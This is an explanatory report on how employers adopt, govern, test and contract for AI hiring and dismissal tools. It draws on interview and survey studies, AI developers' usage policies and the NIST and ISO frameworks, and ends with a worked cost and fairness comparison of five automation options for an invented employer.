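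Most lawyers and economists who have commented still recommend testing. Bussing accepts that employers who look for problems may find them, but thinks finding them early is better than facing a lawsuit like Workday's. National Law Review suggests having lawyers direct the analysis so that it stays confidential, and keeping validation records even if the guidelines disappear. Confidentiality has limits, because applicants' experts can calculate selection rates from the underlying records and New York City's law requires covered employers to publish theirs. A consultant quoted by Bloomberg Government expects many disputes over today's decisions to reach court only after President Trump leaves office, when the next administration may return to the old policy.

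Testing can also protect an employer against claims from men and white applicants, who have the same rights under Title VII. In the experiment by Avery and colleagues, the AI's shortlist had an impact ratio of 0.65 for men. An employer that used this tool and tested only for bias against women would miss the disparity against men, the group most likely to sue.

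## How do organisations decide, and how could they decide better?

Employers that worry about biased hiring tools often seem to buy them anyway. They treat discrimination as a legal or reputational risk, add an audit or a human check, and may never measure whether the tool improves their hiring. They could decide better by comparing the tool with their existing process and agreeing in advance which results would make them stop using it. For the hypothetical employer with 1,000 applicants, such a comparison favours less automation than one based only on staff time.

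### How employers weigh the risks

Elisabeth Kelan, a professor at King's Business School, interviewed 41 HR professionals, technology experts, AI companies and advisers about bias in AI hiring. According to King's College London's *Study finds fairness concerns in AI hiring are often reframed as risks* (2026), they moved between two positions. In the first, which Kelan calls "techno-optimism", they presented AI as a way to reduce human recruiters' biases, for instance by removing personal details or auditing the algorithm. In the second, "techno-hesitation", they accepted that AI might discriminate but then talked about audits, legal exposure, the company's brand or human review. Their concerns rarely led them to oppose a tool, and managing the risk often became part of the argument for using it.

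Treating discrimination as a business risk can be useful because an employer that fears a lawsuit has a reason to pay for testing. But the employer's risk can be much smaller than the harm to applicants. Suppose a tool wrongly denies 40 people an interview each year, and the chance that any of them sues is one in 1,000. A risk manager could reasonably ignore the problem.

Kelan's participants came from the UK, elsewhere in Europe, the US, Australia and the United Arab Emirates. People who build, buy or advise on these tools are less likely than others to oppose them, and interviews show how people talk about a decision rather than how they make it. The study therefore can't show how often employers turn a tool down.

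Kalff and Simbeck (2026), in *AI-Augmented Human Resource Management?*, combined interviews and group discussions with a survey of 410 people in German companies, and found that employers adopted AI in HR mainly to save time and money. Some employers may also be hurrying to catch up. In SHRM's survey, about a third of HR professionals whose organisations had introduced AI thought their HR department was well behind others, although 31% of all respondents worked for organisations with no plans to use AI.

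### Who approves the tools

The people who know most about hiring may have little say. SHRM found that 52% of organisations left HR out of their overall AI strategy, while legal and compliance departments led AI oversight in 37%. This may help explain what Kelan heard, because a lawyer who has to approve a tool will naturally think about lawsuits. But HR professionals are not always well prepared to oversee AI. In states with laws on AI in employment, 57% of them did not know about the laws.

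The employment law firm Littler (2026) surveyed more than 300 US executives, in-house lawyers and HR professionals. It found that 68% of their organisations had a formal AI policy, but only 55% had a process for approving tools or uses. Fewer had an oversight committee (45%), a procedure for checking vendors (45%) or limits on using AI for certain decisions (41%), and 13% had none of the measures in the survey. Among large employers, 70% reported having an approval process. Littler sells advice on these matters, so it benefits if employers feel unprepared.

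An approval process covers only the uses that someone reports. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiters, most of whom felt that they alone controlled hiring decisions. Yet AI often wrote the job descriptions, interview questions and scoring guides, and summarised what candidates had said. One recruiter gave these summaries to hiring managers and said it was very uncommon for anyone to check the transcript. Another could "almost blindly" advance the 15% of applicants an AI agent had approved, but still felt in control because she gave the agent its instructions.

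Many of these recruiters had not freely chosen to use AI. Some had managers who set targets for using it more, and others felt they needed it to cope with AI-written applications. The recruiters reported only small efficiency gains. The researchers contacted 560 people on LinkedIn and interviewed 19, all of whom had used generative AI in hiring, so the results may not hold for recruiters in general. The results still suggest that an employer should ask its recruiters what AI writes and summarises for them, because many would answer "no" if asked whether AI makes decisions.

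### What AI developers allow

The companies that make general-purpose models also restrict their use in employment. The table compares Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Screening, ranking, hiring, promotion, pay, hours, discipline, dismissal | High-stakes actions in employment | Automated decisions that materially harm people's rights, including in employment |
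| What a person must do | Review the recommendation meaningfully, with the training to judge it and the authority to change it | Review the action | Supervise |
| Must the employer tell the person affected? | Yes | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| Inferring emotions at work | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | No specific rule |

Anthropic's current rules took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, and OpenAI's on 20 November. Anthropic's earlier *Usage policy update* had limited the requirements to output that reached consumers and excluded dealings between businesses. The current rules apply to anyone who uses the company's models to recommend a decision about a candidate or worker, and they require review even when the recommendation is to advance an applicant.

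AI developers' terms of use can be stricter than the law. A UK employer may now let software reject applicants if the employer provides the legal safeguards, but using OpenAI's or Anthropic's models to do this without human review would break the developer's rules. OpenAI also bans evaluating people based on their "personal traits", which could rule out scoring an applicant's personality from interview answers if OpenAI interprets the phrase broadly.

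Anthropic exempts internal summaries and analysis that are not themselves the final recommendation, which leaves an important gap in the policies. The recruiters Surati and colleagues interviewed used such summaries, and a summary that leaves out a candidate's best answer can decide the outcome. The policies are also difficult to enforce. A developer can suspend a customer's access, but it cannot easily see whether a recruiter read the file after the model produced a score, and an employer can avoid the terms by running an open model on its own computers.

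### Keeping track of tools and who is responsible for them

An employer's first task is to find out which AI tools it uses. A register lists each tool, its version, the hiring stage where it is used, and its inputs and outputs. It should include recruiters' private use of chatbots as well as software the company bought. Uses that staff hide won't appear in the register, and it doesn't show whether a tool works.

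The employer can then sort the uses into tiers to focus its effort where mistakes matter most. Booking interviews might need only a quick privacy check. Writing interview questions or summarising answers would need regular spot checks against the originals, while scoring, rejecting or disciplining people would need a full trial. Tiers save work, but they can make a risky tool look safe if someone classifies it by its name rather than its effect. For example, a "note-taking" tool belongs in the middle tier at least, and in the top one if managers decide from its notes alone.

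Each tool also needs a named owner who can explain what it does, receives complaints about it and has the authority to switch it off. Without one, the legal department may assume HR is checking the results while HR assumes the vendor is. But naming an owner achieves little if that person's bonus depends on filling jobs quickly. The organisation could require a second person, such as the head of compliance, to approve any decision to keep using the tool after a bad result.

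### Deciding in advance when to stop

In Kelan's interviews, concerns about fairness seldom stopped anyone from using a tool. An employer can reduce this risk by writing down, before it sees any results, what would make it stop. The employer that reads a random 100 of the applications its software rejected might decide to stop if more than ten deserved an interview. If 5% of all the rejected applications deserved one, the employer would stop by chance only about 1% of the time. If 15% did, it would stop about 90% of the time.

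Other conditions could include an impact ratio below a chosen level, a vendor changing the model without notice, or a rise in successful appeals. Such rules can't cover problems that nobody thought to measure, and random variation can trigger them. According to Mondaq's *UK data regulator calls for review of automated recruitment*, the ICO expects employers to review automated recruitment for bias every month. Monthly reviews suit a company with 100,000 applicants. If our employer's 1,000 applications arrived evenly over a year, about 25 a month would come from group B, and only one or two of them would lead to interviews. So it should calculate its ratio from a whole year's data and use the monthly reviews to look for faults and complaints.

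Many employers fall well short of this standard. The ICO found that many of those it spoke to had not fully assessed whether their tools were fair, and that only a few regularly reviewed outcomes for bias. Many of the data protection impact assessments it saw did not meet all the legal requirements.

### Contracts and trial runs

An employer that rents hiring software can test it properly only if the vendor cooperates. Browne Jacobson's *Algorithms in the hiring room* advises employers to write regular discrimination testing into their vendor contracts. A useful contract would also let the employer run its own tests, export every score, get notice before the model changes and leave without a large penalty. Small employers may have to accept a vendor's standard terms, but they can still choose a vendor that offers these rights.

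The contract should say where data on race and sex come from. Technology's Legal Edge's *AI in recruitment* (2026) reports that the ICO was concerned about the widespread use of inferred demographic data, which can make a bias check unreliable because the guesses may be wrong. It also says vendors cannot easily contract out of liability when they are responsible for a model's design, training and output. An employer should be equally cautious about a clause in which the vendor promises to pay for any discrimination, because the employer may recover some money but the clause does not make an unfair decision lawful.

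An employer gets the best evidence by trialling the software alongside its old process. The software scores every applicant, but recruiters make their choices without seeing the scores. Suppose the software's top 100 applicants and the recruiters' 100 choices have 60 people in common. The employer interviews all 140 people on either list, without telling the interviewers which list each person came from. It then compares the pass rates of the 40 people chosen only by the software and the 40 chosen only by recruiters. This adds 40 interviews, or 20 hours at 30 minutes each. If 50% of one group and 30% of the other pass, the difference could still just about be due to chance, so the employer may need to combine several rounds.

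Such a trial does not show what recruiters will do once they can see the scores, or how people rejected by both methods would have performed. The employer therefore needs a second trial of the whole process, with recruiters using the software as they would in practice. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) argues that organisations using language models to screen CVs have few ways to check whether a particular set-up behaves as they intended, and proposes an audit for that purpose. A good laboratory result for the model is not enough, because an employer's instructions, pass mark and recruiters also affect who gets the job.

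Appeals let an organisation keep testing the tool after launch. If reviewers overturn 20% of the rejections they look at, something is probably wrong with the tool or the pass mark. A low rate is harder to interpret, since reviewers may be deferring to the software. Appeals may also make rejection easier to accept. Zhao and Wei cite two studies by Zhou and colleagues in which adding a manager's review after an AI rejection improved applicants' opinions of the organisation. This benefits the employer even if few decisions change, so the employer should also track how many do.

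### What the NIST framework and the ISO standard ask for

Two widely used documents cover most of these practices. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is voluntary and divides the work into four functions:

- Govern: assign responsibility, keep an inventory of AI systems and plan how to retire them.
- Map: describe what the system is for, who could be harmed and how it compares with the alternatives.
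- Measure: test accuracy, fairness and other risks, and collect feedback from the people affected.
- Manage: decide whether to go ahead, deal with the largest risks first and be ready to switch the system off.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its AI. The organisation must assess risks, consider how its systems could affect individuals and society, run internal audits and correct the faults it finds. Unlike the NIST framework, the standard allows an outside body to certify that an organisation meets its requirements.

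Neither document sets a limit on how much unfairness or error an employer should accept. NIST leaves the tolerable level of risk to each organisation. An ISO certificate covers the management system, not the quality of a particular hiring tool, so a certified vendor could still sell software with an impact ratio of 0.41. The documents are most useful as checklists for employers that have no process yet. A firm that hires ten people a year could cover the same steps in a few pages without paying for a certificate.

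### Five options for one employer

The invented employer has 1,000 applicants, 100 places for first interviews and ten jobs. It can use no AI, use AI only to schedule interviews, let AI conduct the interviews while people decide, let AI rank applications for human review, or let AI reject people automatically. All the figures below are assumptions, and an employer should replace them with its own.

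| Assumed figure | Value |
|---|---|
| Reading one application | 3 minutes |
| Arranging one interview by hand | 12 minutes |
| Dealing with exceptions when software arranges interviews | 2 hours in total |
| First interview by a recruiter | 30 minutes |
| Reviewing one AI interview | 10 minutes |
| Rejected applicants who appeal | 5%, at 15 minutes each |
| Recruiter's time | $55 an hour |
| Licence and testing for a tool that interviews or ranks people | $5,000 a year |
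| Value of one standard deviation of job performance | $20,000 per hire per year |

Krpan estimates in *Hiring 2.0* that a person may need a week or more to get through 800 CVs. This is plausible, since reading them at three minutes each would take 40 hours.

Every option except the first includes the scheduling software. In the third, recruiters read every application and the AI interviews the 100 people they choose. In the fourth, recruiters read 300 files: the top 100, the next 100 and a random 100 of the rest. The last two options include appeals for all 900 rejected applicants, because software rejects most or all of them without anyone reading their files.

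| Hours of staff time | Reading | Arranging | Interviewing or reviewing | Appeals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 50 | 20 | 50 | 0 | 120 |
| AI for scheduling only | 50 | 2 | 50 | 0 | 102 |
| AI interviews, human decisions | 50 | 2 | 17 | 0 | 69 |
| AI ranking, human review | 15 | 2 | 50 | 11 | 78 |
| Automatic rejection | 0 | 2 | 50 | 11 | 63 |

Automatic rejection takes the least time, but it saves only 15 hours, or $825, compared with ranking and review. To save that money, the employer gives up the sample it could use to check whether the software is rejecting good people.

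The other criteria are harder to express in numbers:

| | Quality of hire | Fairness | Appeal | Ease of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | Depends on the recruiters | Depends on the recruiters | Someone can reread the file | Nothing to reverse |
| AI for scheduling only | Unchanged | Unchanged if people can also book by phone | Unchanged | Easy |
| AI interviews, human decisions | Promising for high-volume jobs, uncertain for others | Same topics for everyone, but some may drop out | Someone can read the transcript | Easy while recruiters still do some interviews |
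| AI ranking, human review | Unknown until tested | Impact ratio of 0.41 before review | Someone must read the file afresh | Harder once recruiters lose practice |
| Automatic rejection | Unknown, with no routine check | Impact ratio of 0.41 | The only human check on a rejection | Hardest, because rejected applicants have moved on |

The fourth option offers less legal protection than its name suggests. The ICO expects employers to involve a human consistently for every candidate at a given stage, but under this option nobody reads 700 of the files. A UK employer should therefore treat those rejections as automated and provide the safeguards.

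Compared with using AI only for scheduling, AI interviews save 33 hours in each round of hiring, worth about $1,800. The employer would need three rounds a year to recover the tool's $5,000 cost. AI ranking saves 24 hours a round, worth about $1,300, so the employer would need four. An employer that hires once a year should therefore use AI only for scheduling, unless a tool improves the quality of its hires.

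Even a small improvement in the quality of hires could be worth more than the staff time. With ten hires, a rise of 0.025 standard deviations in average performance would be worth $5,000 a year, enough to pay for the tool, while a fall of the same size would cost as much. The employer may gain more without AI by switching from unstructured to structured interviews. On the average validities given earlier, if it chooses the best 10% of candidates, the switch raises expected performance by about 0.40 standard deviations, or $80,000 a year for ten hires. That is probably too high, since people who reach the interview differ less from one another than applicants in general do, but a quarter of it would still exceed every saving in the table.

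On these assumptions, the employer should automate scheduling, have recruiters ask everyone the same job-related questions, and try AI interviews only if it hires several times a year. It should not use its current ranking tool until it has looked for a fairer version and tested whether the scores predict anything.

### Which facts would change the choice

Staff time depends most on the number of applicants. With 10,000 applicants for the same 100 interviews, reading every file takes 500 hours. Using AI only for scheduling therefore requires 552 hours of staff time in total, while AI ranking with human review requires about 191, including 124 for appeals. The difference is worth almost $20,000, which makes a well-tested ranking tool hard to refuse. Automatic rejection still saves only another 15 hours, because the sample the recruiter reviews does not have to grow with the number of applicants.

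The employer also needs to know how its recruiters treat the two groups. A tool with an impact ratio of 0.41 would be an improvement if recruiters working alone reached only 0.30, even though 0.41 looks unacceptable by itself. If they reached 0.90, the tool would make hiring much less equal. Few employers can make this comparison at present, because most have never calculated the ratio for their own recruiters.

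Applicants' reactions could change the result too. If 25 of the 100 people invited to an AI interview asked for a person instead, recruiters would save 25 hours instead of 33. If strong candidates withdrew without asking, the loss in quality could easily exceed the saving. A trial should therefore record who leaves at each stage as well as who gets the job.

### Why dismissal is different

A wrong decision does more harm when the same employer is choosing whom to dismiss. A wrongly dismissed worker loses an income they already had, whereas a wrongly rejected applicant loses an interview, which on average meant a one-in-ten chance of one of these jobs.

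Suppose the employer dismisses 50 workers a year and a proper investigation takes eight hours. Letting software decide alone would save at most 400 hours, or $22,000, a year. If a mistaken dismissal costs the worker six months' pay ($25,000) and the employer $10,000 to find a replacement, one extra mistake a year would outweigh the saving. These figures are assumptions too, but they would have to be badly wrong for automatic dismissal to make sense.

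With only 50 cases a year, the employer would also struggle to tell whether the software was fair, because chance alone would often push the ratio between two groups' dismissal rates below 0.8. The employer would need several years of data to detect anything but a very large bias. A trial on past cases would help if someone had investigated those cases properly and recorded the findings.

When considering a dismissal, an employer could use AI to arrange meetings and collect records, and have a manager check those records and hear the worker's side before deciding. The employer should not use AI to rank workers for dismissal, because a manager who starts with the name at the top of a list may look only for evidence against that person. The employer should also hear any appeal before the dismissal takes effect. Keeping someone who earns $50,000 on the payroll for an extra week costs about $960,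 far less than correcting a mistaken dismissal after they have left.
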